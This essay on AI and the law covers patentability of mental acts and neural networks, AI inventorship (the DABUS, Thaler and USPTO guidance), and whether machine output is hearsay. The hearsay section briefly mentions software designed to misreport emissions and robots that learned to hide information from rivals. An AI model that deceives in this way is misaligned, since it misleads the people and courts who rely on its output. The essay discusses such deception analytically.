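Most of the disputes are about the words "as such". The exclusion is trivial to avoid if a method stops being a mental act "as such" once a computer carries it out, but much of the software industry is at risk if it doesn't. For about twenty years, the European Patent Office (EPO) and the British courts handled this problem differently.

### Two stages at the European Patent Office

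An EPO examiner first asks whether the claim involves any technical means. A claim that includes hardware, however ordinary, is a claim to an invention, so Article 52(2) does not exclude it. Lawyers call this the "any hardware" approach. In *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents*, the UK Supreme Court judges Briggs and Leggatt (2026) quote an earlier English summary of the approach that counts even a pencil and paper as hardware. American judges treat pencil and paper as an extension of the mind, so a claim that includes them can fall within the American exclusion but outside the European one.

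The first stage can be this easy because the second is harder. In *COMVIK* (2002), an EPO appeal board held that only features contributing to an invention's technical character can support an inventive step. The examiner starts from the closest earlier technology, works out what technical problem the invention solves, and asks whether the technical features of the solution were obvious. A non-technical aim can go into the statement of the problem, as a requirement the solution must meet. Suppose someone devises a new kind of auction and runs it on an ordinary server. The examiner imagines giving the auction rules to a programmer and asks whether making a server follow them would take any technical ingenuity. If not, the application fails, however original the auction is.

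The EPO's highest tribunal, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, approved both stages in *G 1/19* (2021), a case about simulating the movement of pedestrians. It described the sorting of features as an intermediate step between them. This step depends on what each feature does in the invention as a whole. A formula that is non-technical on its own counts if it helps to solve a technical problem, such as controlling a motor, while hardware that plays no part in the solution doesn't count.

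### Marking exam scripts

An EPO appeal board ruled on the University of Cambridge's application to patent a program for marking English exams taken by speakers of other languages in *T 0761/20 (Automated script grading/UNIVERSITY OF CAMBRIDGE) 22-05-2023* (2023).

The program turns each script into a list of numbers, *x*, that represent features of its language. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results to get a score, *w·x*, and converts the score into a grade. It learns the weights from pairs of scripts that people have already ranked. When it gives the worse script the higher score, the training procedure adds the difference between the two lists, *d* (better minus worse), to the weights. This correction raises the better script's score relative to the other's by *d·d*, which is positive whenever the lists differ, so on its own it moves the pair towards the right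 order. In Cambridge's tests, the program agreed with human markers almost as well as the markers agreed with each other.

The claim was to a method carried out by a computer, so it passed the first stage. At the second, the board found no technical contribution inside the computer, because the design did not depend on how computers work internally. The training procedure, taken alone, was a mathematical method. The American patent office was more generous in *Desjardins*, where an improvement in how a model learned was enough to save the claim.

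The remaining question was whether the program's purpose was technical. The board called marking "a cognitive task" and thought it partly subjective, but was willing to assume that the program did what Cambridge said it did. It rejected the argument that replacing human labour is always a technical achievement, because a technical purpose would then no longer be a real requirement. Cambridge also argued that its program contributed to "educational technology" and wanted the Enlarged Board to explain what makes a field technological, but the appeal board declined to refer the question. In its view, a technical effect needs at least an indirect link to physical reality, inside or outside the computer. The EPO's *Abstract on EPC2000 Art 052 for the decision T0761/20 of 22.05.2023* records that marking scripts had no such link, so there was no inventive step.

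The program's accuracy therefore made no difference. A program that marked better than any examiner would have failed for the same reason.

### What counts as a mental act in Britain

British judges disagreed for years about how widely to read the exclusion of mental acts from patents. On the wide reading, it covers any method of a kind that people can perform mentally, even when the patent claims only a computer performing it. On the narrow reading, it covers only patents that someone could infringe by thinking. A claim to a computer that calculates square roots would be excluded on the wide reading but not on the narrow one, although it might still fail as a mathematical method or a computer program.

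The leading decision concerns an application by Halliburton, an oil services company, to patent a method of designing drill bits. An engineer proposes a design, and a computer simulates the bit cutting through rock. The computer divides each cutting element and the rock into a three-dimensional mesh and calculates the forces on each segment. The engineer then changes the design, runs the simulation again and compares the results. The UK Intellectual Property Office refused the application because it considered this a method for performing a mental act.

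The refusal had some authority behind it. A judge in *Fujitsu* (1997) had provisionally preferred the wide reading, and many lawyers thought that *Halliburton v Smith* (2005), about an earlier drill-bit patent, had adopted it. But in *Aerotel* (2006) the Court of Appeal doubted that the exclusion went much beyond things like tricks for mental arithmetic and memory, and a High Court judge chose the narrow reading in *Kapur* (2008). Birss (2011) did the same in *Re Halliburton Energy Services Inc*. He thought the wide reading was uncertain and saw no good reason for it, whereas the narrow one had the clear purpose of preventing "patent infringement by thought alone". He also reinterpreted the 2005 decision, pointing out that the claims were not limited to a computer, so an engineer could have infringed them just by doing the calculations.

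Halliburton's new claim did not contain the word "computer" either, but Birss held that any skilled reader would understand the simulations to be computer simulations. No one could perform the method by purely mental means, so the exclusion did not apply. The Office then adopted the narrow reading, according to D Young & Co's *Scope of Mental Act Exclusion Clarified and Reduced*. British law thus rejected the American courts' test of whether a process could be performed in the mind.

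Birss still had to deal with the exclusion for computer programs, so he looked at the task the program performed. Designing drill bits is engineering, so the claim was to more than a program. A program for trading securities would have failed, because a business method remains a business method when a computer carries it out. The same phrase in the statute therefore contains a function test for business methods and something close to a human-source test for mental acts. The narrow reading also assumes that nothing a computer does is itself a mental act, which a functionalist could dispute but no one in the case had any reason to.

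### *Emotional Perception* and the end of *Aerotel*

In April 2019 Mashtraxx applied for a patent on a system that recommends music or other media, and later transferred the application to Emotional Perception AI. The system uses a neural network, which is a set of artificial neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and an adjustable number called a bias, and applies a mathematical function to the total.

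The developers train the network on pairs of tracks and measure two distances between the tracks in each pair. One is based on people's descriptions, such as "happy and exciting" or "sad and relaxing", which software converts into numbers. The other is based on physical properties such as tempo, tone, volume and rhythm. If the descriptions are close but the physical measurements are far apart, training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs for the two tracks closer together. The trained network can take a track that nobody has described and find others likely to produce a similar emotional response, using only physical properties.

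The Office refused the application in June 2022 as a computer program "as such". Three courts then considered whether a neural network is a program for a computer.

| Court | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High Court (2023) | No | No human gave the trained network its instructions |
| Court of Appeal (2024) | Yes | A computer is any machine that processes information, and the weights instruct it |
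| Supreme Court (2026) | Yes | The whole network is a set of instructions that a computer can follow |

The High Court's answer depended on the Office's concession that a network built directly into electronic hardware has no program. The judge saw no relevant difference when an ordinary computer ran the same network. The Office changed its position on appeal and won.

In the Supreme Court, Briggs and Leggatt thought the Court of Appeal's definition of a computer was too broad because it would include smoke detectors and old-fashioned jukeboxes, which people don't use to perform computations. They thought the company's own definition was too narrow because it required a central processing unit that carries out instructions in sequence. They refused to tie the Convention to "a particular technology which happens currently to be prevalent", and pointed to analogue computers in the past and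 quantum computers in the future. In their view, a program is any set of instructions that some kind of computer can follow to manipulate data in a desired way.

The judges held that a neural network fits this description. The same network can run on an ordinary computer or on specially built circuits, so it is abstract, not a machine. The layers, the connections and the function that each neuron applies are part of the program, along with the weights. The judges treated weights as instructions because different weights make the machine process the same input differently, and they rejected the argument by the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys and the IP Federation that weights are merely data. It also did not matter that training had produced the weights, because computers often write programs for other computers and there is no legal reason to distinguish those programs from ones that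 people write.

Applying *Aerotel*, the British test since 2006, the High Court had held that the invention was not excluded even if a network was a program, and the Court of Appeal had held that it was excluded. *Aerotel* required an examiner to interpret the claim, identify what the inventor had contributed, ask whether the contribution fell solely within excluded matter, and check that it was technical. The Supreme Court kept only the first step, because British courts normally follow the Enlarged Board on what the Convention means, and *G 1/19* was incompatible with *Aerotel*. Briggs and Leggatt also saw merit in the EPO's criticism that looking for a contribution at the outset confuses whether something is an invention with whether it is new or inventive. The British patent office replied that nobody had identified a case that would have come out differently under the European approach.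 The judges thought this irrelevant, since a court can't keep a mistaken interpretation just because it does no harm.

The company easily passed the "any hardware" test, since a neural network needs some hardware to run on and the claims also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device. The Court sent the application back to the Office, which must still decide which features contribute to the invention's technical character and whether, on that basis, the invention is new and inventive. The Court allowed British examiners to keep their own method of assessing inventive step, and gave only general guidance on how to sort the features because nobody had argued the point.

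European decisions are discouraging for Emotional Perception's main selling point, its better recommendations. Mondaq's *Review of EPO software decisions in 2023* describes one in which a board held that recommending media is not technical, but gave credit for reducing the network traffic and storage that the system's training data required. The Court of Appeal had taken a similar view of Emotional Perception's recommendations, finding the reasons for them "subjective and cognitive", in the words of the law firm Maucher Jenkins. The company's claim that its system works more quickly and simply than others may prove more useful than its claim to make better recommendations.

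### Could a brain be a computer?

The Supreme Court defined a computer by what it does, regardless of what it is made of, so a brain might qualify. Briggs and Leggatt mention "the limited computing power of the human brain". If brains compute and the material is irrelevant, a method of thinking looks like a program for a computer.

The judgment does not go that far. The judges described a computer as a physical machine. They mentioned the brain only to compare artificial neurons loosely with real ones, or to contrast its limited powers of calculation with a computer's. The structure of Article 52 provides a stronger argument. If a brain were a computer, it would also be hardware. Every method of performing a mental act uses a brain, so every such method would clear the first stage, and the exclusion for mental acts would exclude nothing. For patent purposes, then, a person's brain cannot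 be a technical means. A manufactured device that calculated with living neurons would probably count as a computer, because the Court refused to tie that word to present technology.

The argument that a network is abstract because different hardware can run it resembles Putnam's argument from multiple realisability, but Putnam was defining mental states, while the judges were defining programs. Searle could have agreed with the judges, since he never denied that very different machines can run the same program.

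### What "technical" leaves undecided

An EPO examiner can apply the word "technical" without deciding whether a machine thinks. The second stage depends on what problem the machine solves, and the answer would be the same if the machine had a mind.

But nobody has managed to define "technical". The Enlarged Board declined to try in *G 1/19*, reasoning that the term must remain open. In a passage of *Symbian* (2008) that Birss quotes, the English Court of Appeal called a barrister's attack on the word's vagueness "not unjustified" and accepted that the problem might never be "wholly satisfactorily soluble". The board in the Cambridge case held that an invention contributes to a field of technology if it solves a technical problem, but this only explains one use of the word by another.

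Requiring a link to physical reality is more helpful, because it explains why measuring something is usually technical. It still leaves a lot to judgment, since almost any output can have physical consequences. An exam grade, for example, may determine whether someone moves to another country. Birss had no doubt that designing drill bits was technical, even though Halliburton's claim did not include making one. But Mondaq's *Review of EPO software decisions in 2021* explains that under *G 1/19* it is not enough for a simulation to be based on technical principles or to form part of a design process. Calculated results need a technical use that the claim at least implies. Halliburton's claim might therefore face more objections today.

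Boards also use mental terms at the second stage. They have described diagnosing illness as an intellectual exercise rather than a technical process, according to Mondaq's *Review of EPO software decisions in 2024*, much as the Cambridge board described marking as cognitive. These terms describe the task rather than the machine, and they cannot be the whole test, since designing a drill bit takes as much thought as marking an essay. Subject matter seems to separate the two, since one concerns steel and rock and the other language. The developer of a system that weighs legal arguments would probably get no credit for how well it weighs them, but might get some for reducing the storage it uses.

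British examiners now face a version of the question that Birss answered in 2011. A claim that includes hardware no longer falls within the exclusion for mental acts on either reading. But at the intermediate step, examiners treat a feature as non-technical if, on its own, it would fall within the list in Article 52(2). On the narrow reading, a computer's evaluation of an essay is not a mental act, so examiners have no reason to discount it on that ground. The EPO can discount it anyway, because it treats the list as examples of what is not technical. If British examiners do the same, they will often reach the result the wide reading would have produced, without deciding what a mental act is.

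## Inventors: conception as an act of a human mind

A method that falls outside these exclusions still needs an inventor. The right to a patent first belongs to that person, even if an employer ends up owning it, and American courts identify the inventor by asking who conceived the invention. Although courts can treat a method as a mental process because a person could perform it mentally, conception requires that a particular person actually formed the idea of the invention in their mind.

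### What conception requires

The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), about AZT, the first drug approved for treating AIDS. In October 1984 a scientist at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome picked AZT and several other compounds for tests against two mouse viruses. AZT did well, and by February 6, 1985 the company had drafted a patent application that covered the compound, the doses and the treatment of HIV patients, but had not yet tested AZT on HIV. It sent a sample under a code name to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where scientists had a line of human cells for testing drugs against the live virus. On February 20 they reported that the sample worked.

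Two companies that wanted to sell generic AZT later argued that the NIH scientists were joint inventors. One had a licence from the government, which it said owned the scientists' share. The court held that the scientists were not inventors of the treatment. It defined conception as forming in the inventor's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" as it will be used in practice. The idea is complete when someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. A general goal, such as finding a cure for AIDS, is not enough. Carrying out the idea, which includes discovering whether it works, is a separate stage called reduction to practice. The NIH scientists had skills that very few people had, but they used them to test an idea that was already complete.

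Under the court's test, inventors need not believe that the invention will work, and their reasons for choosing it are irrelevant, but they must have had the idea in their minds. The court treated the draft application only as evidence, because conception occurs "in the inventors' minds, not on paper".

One of the company's six patents covered the use of AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. The company argued that this was an obvious result of treating the virus. The majority said that what a skilled person could have thought of did not matter, and sent the case back to the trial court to determine whether the inventors had the idea before an NIH study of patients showed the effect. Judge Lourie, who wrote *Oasis* three decades later, dissented on this point. He thought the rise in T-cells was an inevitable result of the treatment, not a second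 invention.

Nobody can inspect a mental act, so courts require independent evidence of conception, preferably a document written at the time and detailed enough for a skilled reader to make the invention. Treating such a document as proof assumes that the people who produced it had the idea first. A language model can now write one, and the assumption fails if the model also supplied the idea.

### The DABUS cases

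Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, set out to establish that a machine could be an inventor. He filed patent applications around the world for a food container and a light beacon, and named DABUS, an AI system he owned, as the sole inventor. Thaler said he had contributed nothing to the conception. The American and British patent offices didn't challenge this account, so the judges in both countries assumed it was true.

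The Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be human. Judge Stark wrote that the court did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. Since 2011 the Act has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, and by the time of *Thaler* the Supreme Court had held that this word ordinarily means a human being. The Act also refers to the inventor as "himself or herself", not "itself".

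Stark came closest to the question of machine minds when he discussed the oath in which inventors must declare that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. He expressly left open whether an AI system can form beliefs, and said only that nothing in the record showed that one could. Earlier decisions against DABUS had relied on the need for conception in a human mind, but the Federal Circuit did not discuss conception, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2022) pointed out.

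In *University of Utah v. Max-Planck* (2013), the same court had written, "To perform this mental act, inventors must be natural persons". Stark quoted the sentence from the word "inventors" onwards, leaving out the reference to a mental act. His ruling is therefore a human-source test, which would still exclude DABUS even if it were proved able to think. Legal personality would not make DABUS an inventor either, since companies have it and still cannot be inventors.

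The British statute, the Patents Act 1977, is less explicit. It defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, which might describe a machine. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin read the phrase together with the rest of its section, which allows a patent to go to the inventor, to someone with a prior right to the invention, such as an employer, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". All of these rights trace back to an inventor, who Kitchin held must be a natural person.

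He also held that DABUS "did not devise any relevant invention", although he had to assume that it had produced both designs by itself. That holding follows from his definition of a deviser as a person, not from a view about machine minds. To avoid prejudging whether DABUS had invented anything, Kitchin wrote that it had created or generated "technical advances". He agreed with Elisabeth Laing, a judge in the court below, that Parliament did not have thinking machines in mind in 1977, whether or not they could devise inventions then.

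Thaler also argued that he owned whatever his machine produced, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. Kitchin rejected the comparison because that rule applies to physical things, not to ideas for devices. In the Court of Appeal, Birss, the judge in *Halliburton*, had agreed that a machine could not be an inventor, but would have let the applications proceed because Thaler had honestly stated who devised the inventions and why he claimed them. The Supreme Court rejected that approach. Kitchin added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool".

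### The copyright case

An American copyright ruling is more direct about machine minds. Thaler tried to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing an AI system called the Creativity Machine as its author. In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Millett held that a human being must be the author "in the first instance". The Copyright Act does not define "author", so she looked at provisions that fit people and not machines. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. She wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything" (quoted in Blaszczyk, 2025).

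Thaler disputed some of this in comments to AEI, an American think tank. He said that machines do have lifespans, since his own computers decline within five to ten years, and that DABUS has a "neural fingerprint" more sophisticated than a signature. But Millett did not require an author to have a lifespan or a signature, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Robots Are Coming—But They Still Can’t Register Copyright*. She treated these features, like the capacity to intend, as clues to what Congress meant by "author". Millett did take a view about minds, but the other clues would still point to human authors if that view were wrong.

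The case did not settle whether a person who uses AI to make a picture is its author. Thaler had waived the argument that he was the author, so the D.C. Circuit did not consider it. The Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The government's lawyers had urged the refusal, while people on both sides of the debate had asked the Court to clarify the law (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). The Court had also refused to hear the *Vidal' case in 2023, but neither refusal means that it agreed with the rulings.

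### From "significant contribution" to "tool"

*Vidal* left open how the law treats inventions people make with the help of AI, which are far more common than the kind Thaler described. The US Patent and Trademark Office addressed these in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on February 13, 2024. The guidance borrowed a test for joint inventors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998). Each inventor must contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice, make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what is already well known.

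The office applied this test even to someone working alone with an AI system. It accepted that the system may perform acts that would count as inventorship if a human performed them, so the person's own contribution could be too small. At least one human had to contribute significantly to every claim, and the applicant had to cancel or amend any claim that did not meet this requirement.

On November 28, 2025, a new director, John Squires, withdrew all of this. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) limits the *Pannu* test to disputes among human contributors. Squires wrote that AI systems may "generate ideas" but remain tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases. Someone working alone with AI is the inventor if they conceived the invention under the ordinary standard in *Burroughs Wellcome*.

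The case law had not changed in between. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the new guidance to a change of administration and compare it to telling referees to enforce the same rules with a different emphasis. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025) notes that the office presented the guidance as carrying out President Trump's executive order on American leadership in AI.

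On paper, the new standard is stricter for a person working alone, who in 2024 needed a significant share of the conception and now needs all of it. In practice it may be looser, because Squires also wrote that the question is whether a human "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention" (limitations are the elements that a claim requires). Anyone who has read and understood a model's answer has that knowledge. Squires did not explain whether knowledge obtained from the machine is enough.

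Calling AI a tool means that the system gets no share of the invention, but it doesn't establish that the user had the idea. Unlike a microscope, a system that generates ideas may supply the solution itself. Squires cited cases that let inventors use "the services, ideas, and aid of others", but someone who receives a complete invention from a colleague has not conceived it.

### Who conceived an idea that came from AI?

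Suppose three engineers ask an AI system for a better way to reroute power around a damaged electricity grid. The system generates all the main ideas of a patentable method. The engineers check that it works, simplify it and explain it more clearly.

To count as inventors, people must point to a contribution beyond setting a goal or carrying out a finished idea.

| What the engineers did | Is it conception? |
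|---|---|
| Asked for a better method | No, because this is only a goal. In 2024 the patent office thought that a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution might be a significant contribution |
| Checked that the method works | Normally no, because this is reduction to practice, as at the NIH |
| Explained the method more clearly | No, because the method is the same |
| Replaced several steps with a simpler one | Possibly, if the claim includes the new step |
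| Read the answer and saw its value | Disputed |

The people who built the AI system are unlikely to be the inventors. Under the 2024 guidance, someone who trains a system to solve a specific problem might be an inventor, but the developers of a general-purpose model have probably never thought about this grid. Owning or supervising the system does not make someone an inventor either. To patent the original method as well as their simpler version, the engineers will have to rely on the last row of the table.

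Recognising an invention can arguably complete its conception. American courts hold that nobody conceives an invention without appreciating it, and the 2024 guidance quotes a ruling that an "unrecognized accidental creation" does not count. The Patent Act also covers people who "discovered" something. A chemist who finds an unexpected residue in a flask and works out that it is a useful new plastic may be its inventor, although she never planned to make it. If an AI system is laboratory equipment, its answer is like the residue, and the first person to understand it has made the discovery.

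But the chemist had to work out what the residue was, whereas the engineers received an explanation. In 2024 the USPTO advised that a person who only recognises an AI system's output as an invention is not necessarily an inventor, particularly if the output's properties and usefulness are apparent to ordinary specialists. It relied on *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), in which the Federal Circuit held that taking over someone else's invention and appreciating it is not conception. A lawyer for the engineers could reply that an AI system isn't "someone else", but reading a solution is different from devising one, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

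Recognition should probably count only when the human supplies something important that the output lacked. A researcher who discovers that one of ten thousand machine-generated molecules can treat an infection has a good claim to have invented the treatment, but a researcher who learns this from a model's report that also gives the dose and the reasons does not, even if they run the first successful test. On this view, it will be harder for people to qualify as inventors as AI systems get better at explaining their outputs.

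If nobody conceived the grid method, nobody can validly patent it in the United States, and the engineers cannot change that by naming someone else as the inventor. In Britain, too, nobody could claim the right to patent it through an inventor. Once the engineers published the method, anyone could use it unless another patent prevented it.

In practice, an examiner might never find out. The American patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors, and the British office does not investigate plausible statements of inventorship. The problem would more likely emerge years later, when the patent owner sued a company for infringement and the company demanded the engineers' chat logs. If the logs showed that the AI system had supplied all the main ideas, the company could use them to challenge the patent's validity.

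### The "flash of genius"

Patent law has dropped an apparent test of the inventor's mind before. In *Cuno Engineering v. Automatic Devices* (1941), the Supreme Court struck down a patent on a cordless car cigar lighter that switched itself off when hot. Justice Douglas, who later wrote *Benson*, held that a new device must show "the flash of creative genius" and not just the skill of the trade. Taken literally, this test would have denied patents to people who invented by patient experiment.

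Congress responded in the Patent Act of 1952. Section 103 bars patents on obvious inventions but provides that how an invention was made does not count against it. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court acknowledged that Congress had meant to abolish the flash test, but insisted that Douglas's phrase had been only rhetorical and did not concern the inventor's frame of mind. Courts now apply an objective standard, asking whether the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill.

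Thaler relied on this sentence in *Vidal*, arguing that a ban on machine inventors makes patentability depend on how an invention came about. The Federal Circuit replied that section 103 does not override a provision about who may be an inventor. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it does not settle whether Congress should go further.

Conception would be harder to replace than the flash of genius. The flash test was used to decide whether an invention was good enough to patent, and courts can decide that by comparing the invention with earlier technology, without examining anyone's thinking. Conception determines whose invention it is. If Congress abolished the conception requirement, it would need another way to choose the first owner, such as giving the right to whoever ran the AI system.

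However, conception has already lost one of its main uses. When two Americans independently invented the same thing, they used to dispute who had conceived it first. Under the America Invents Act of 2011, priority generally goes to the first inventor to file a patent application. The same Act added the definition of an inventor as an "individual", which was the basis for the ruling against Thaler.

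### Incentives, disclosure and false names

The 2024 guidance defended the human requirement partly by quoting the trial judge in *Perlmutter*, who wrote that non-human actors need no incentive to create. That is true of machines, but the companies that pay for them respond to incentives. A drug also needs expensive clinical trials, whoever or whatever thought of it, and a company may not pay for them if rivals can copy the result. Regulators give new drugs some protection, though it may be shorter than a patent's. The case for a patent is much weaker when a model can produce a useful method for a few dollars and testing it costs little. The USPTO's other concern in 2024, that patents on inventions made without human ingenuity would lock up ideas people need, is strongest for such methods.

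Thaler also argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage disclosure, because an applicant must publish how the invention works. The Federal Circuit called his policy arguments speculative. The disclosure argument is more plausible for a manufacturing process, which a company could keep secret if it could not get a patent, than for a product that rivals can buy and take apart.

The argument about falsely named inventors is stronger. Thaler told AEI that machines would generate an explosion of new concepts, "many of which humans will claim as their own". Applicants get no patent if they name the machine as the inventor, but may get one if they name themselves. American inventors must formally declare that they believe themselves to be the original inventors, but this will not deter everyone, and some people will sincerely overestimate their part in a long exchange with a model.

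Dropping the conception requirement would remove that temptation but create another, for employers to credit a machine with an employee's idea. British employees can claim compensation for inventions of outstanding benefit to their employer, and inventors have a right to be named on the patent, so the employee could lose money and recognition. A new rule would therefore still need a way to establish what people had contributed, even if a patent no longer depended on it.

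The British and American judges left these choices to legislators. In the meantime, American examiners could nearly abolish the conception requirement by accepting that anyone who understands an AI system's answer is its inventor, which the 2025 guidance arguably allows. But the guidance does not bind courts. If judges apply *Burroughs Wellcome* strictly, they could invalidate patents granted on that basis long after companies have invested in them.

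## Hearsay and cross-examination: whether a machine can make a statement

If a company challenged the engineers' patent on the grid method, it would offer their chat logs as evidence of where the idea came from. An American judge would have to apply the hearsay rule to what the engineers typed, but not to the AI system's replies. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true, and under the Federal Rules of Evidence only a person can make a statement.

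### Why courts distrust hearsay

Suppose a bystander tells a police officer that a car was doing 61 miles an hour, and the officer repeats this at the driver's trial. Her statement could mislead the jurors in four ways, which lawyers call the hearsay dangers. She may have lied (insincerity), or she may have been talking about a different car (ambiguity). Her memory may have failed before she spoke to the officer, or she may have misjudged the speed (faulty perception). Jurors can't judge how reliable she is from her words alone, whereas they can examine physical evidence such as a bloodstained knife themselves.

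If the bystander testifies in court, the oath mainly discourages her from lying, because she could be prosecuted for perjury. Cross-examination can address all four dangers. The driver's lawyer can ask whether she knows the driver, which car she meant, when she first mentioned the figure and how she judged speed from the pavement at night. The officer can't answer these questions for her, so courts exclude her remark unless it fits one of many exceptions, such as the one for a cry of alarm made before there was time to invent a story.

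### A person's assertion, intended as one

Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's spoken or written assertion, or conduct, if the person intended it as an assertion. A statement is hearsay if the person did not make it while testifying at the current trial and a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. An employee's shout of "wet floor" isn't hearsay if the shop offers it only to show that customers had a warning, because its truth doesn't matter for that purpose.

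Rule 801 does not define "assertion", as *Assertion and Hearsay* notes, but the requirement of intention narrows the term. In a classic English example, a sea captain inspects a ship and then sails in it with his family. His conduct suggests that the ship was sound, but he didn't mean to tell anybody so, and under the rule he made no statement. He may have misjudged the ship, but the hearsay rule does not exclude evidence of his conduct, because people seldom act as he did in order to deceive a court.

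The hearsay rule covers only statements made by a person, whom it calls a declarant, so it does not cover a machine's output. The leading case is *United States v. Washington* (2007), in which Judge Niemeyer wrote for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Three technicians had put a driver's blood through a gas chromatograph, which separates a sample into its chemical components, and had given some 20 pages of printout to the laboratory's director. The director, who had never seen the sample, testified that the blood contained alcohol and the drug PCP. The driver argued that the printouts were the technicians' hearsay. Niemeyer held that the technicians had made no statement about the contents of the blood, because they knew only what the machine printed. The only source was the machine, which cannot be a declarant. He contrasted the chromatograph with a typewriter or telephone, which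 transmits what its user wants to say.

Judge Michael dissented. He attributed the results to the technicians who had helped produce them, and would have exempted only output that a computer generates without human assistance or input. But the technicians could have testified to the contents of the blood only by reading out the printout. They could have explained how they handled the sample, which Niemeyer treated as a matter of authentication, the separate requirement to show that evidence is what its proponent claims.

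The Ninth Circuit took the same approach to a map. Border agents had arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado at night in a remote area, and he said the agents had strayed into Mexico. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a digital tack north of the border, labelled with coordinates that matched those on an agent's GPS device. In *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado*, Kozinski (2015) held that the satellite picture made no assertion, but the labelled tack did. If someone had placed and labelled the tack by hand, it would have been "classic hearsay", like an X on a treasure map. The judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth, got an identical tack and concluded that the program had placed it.

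Kozinski accepted that the program made "the relevant assertion", but held that it wasn't a statement because a program is not a person. Under this rule, an assertion counts as a statement only if a person makes it. Like Niemeyer, he left malfunction and tampering to the rules on authentication.

### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment also gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors may not use an absent witness's testimonial statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. A statement is testimonial, roughly, if its main purpose is to provide evidence for a prosecution. Niemeyer held that the printout raised no confrontation issue because no declarant had made it.

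*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) shows the limit of that reasoning. An analyst had certified the level of alcohol in a driver's blood. By the time of the trial the analyst was on unpaid leave, and prosecutors called a colleague who had not watched the test. The state's highest court allowed this because it thought the analyst had merely copied a number from a machine. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived sealed and that he had followed the laboratory's procedure, and the colleague could not answer questions about what he had done. Justice Sotomayor added that the state had not tried to offer a machine's printout alone. The Fourth Circuit was still applying *Washington* four years later, in *United States v. Drayton*.

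In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an expert gave his own opinion that seized substances were illegal drugs, but relied on the notes of an analyst who had left the laboratory. Justice Kagan held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and the statements support it only if they are true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. The director in *Washington* also relied on absent colleagues, so a defendant in a similar case now has a stronger objection to anything the technicians wrote about which sample they tested or how they diluted it. The machine's graphs remain outside the confrontation right as long as courts hold that machines make no statements.

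### Sections 115 and 129 in England

English criminal law similarly defines a statement, in section 115 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, as "any representation of fact or opinion made by a person by whatever means", so a machine cannot make one. The hearsay provisions apply only if one of the person's purposes was to make someone else believe the matter stated, or to make another person act or a machine operate on the basis that it was true. They can therefore cover a statement that a person makes to a machine.

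Section 129 adds a rule that Rule 801 lacks. It covers a representation of fact made "otherwise than by a person" whose accuracy depends on information that a person supplied, directly or indirectly. A party can use the representation to prove the fact only by also proving that the information was accurate. If an agent had typed the coordinates into Google Earth in an English case, the prosecution would have had to prove that those coordinates were right. The section preserves a presumption that mechanical devices were properly set or calibrated, so it mainly tests the information people put into a machine rather than the machine itself.

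The word "indirectly" is hard to apply to language models. Their accuracy depends on enormous amounts of human-written text, and no prosecutor could prove all of it accurate. A court would probably confine the section to information about the particular case, since the section would otherwise exclude almost everything a language model produced.

### Dangers inside the machine

A machine can also mislead a jury even when all the information people gave it was accurate. Andrea Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), argues that machines have "black box dangers" comparable to those of human witnesses. A machine has no dishonest character, but people may design it to produce falsehoods, as Volkswagen engineers did with software that misreported diesel emissions. It may also learn to deceive. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress information that would have led other robots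 to the food.

Machine output can be ambiguous, just as human testimony can. An eyewitness who says he is "damn sure" may mean 80% sure when jurors assume 99%, and jurors can misread a diagnostic program's "most likely" in the same way. Roth groups mistakes of perception and reasoning as analytical error. One example is a coding mistake in DNA software that changed the match statistics in several Australian cases, usually by no more than a factor of ten.

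Some defendants have argued that the programmer is the true source of a machine's output and must testify. Roth rejects this, because someone who programs a breath tester has not observed the driver's breath. The programmer is more like the professor who trained an expert witness, and courts don't require the professor to appear. Roth also opposes a hearsay rule for machines. The rule relies on oaths and cross-examination, which don't work on machines, and courts turned to machines partly because people are unreliable. The exceptions to the rule would also fit badly, since, as a Pace University law school blog points out, an AI system can't be startled into an excited utterance.

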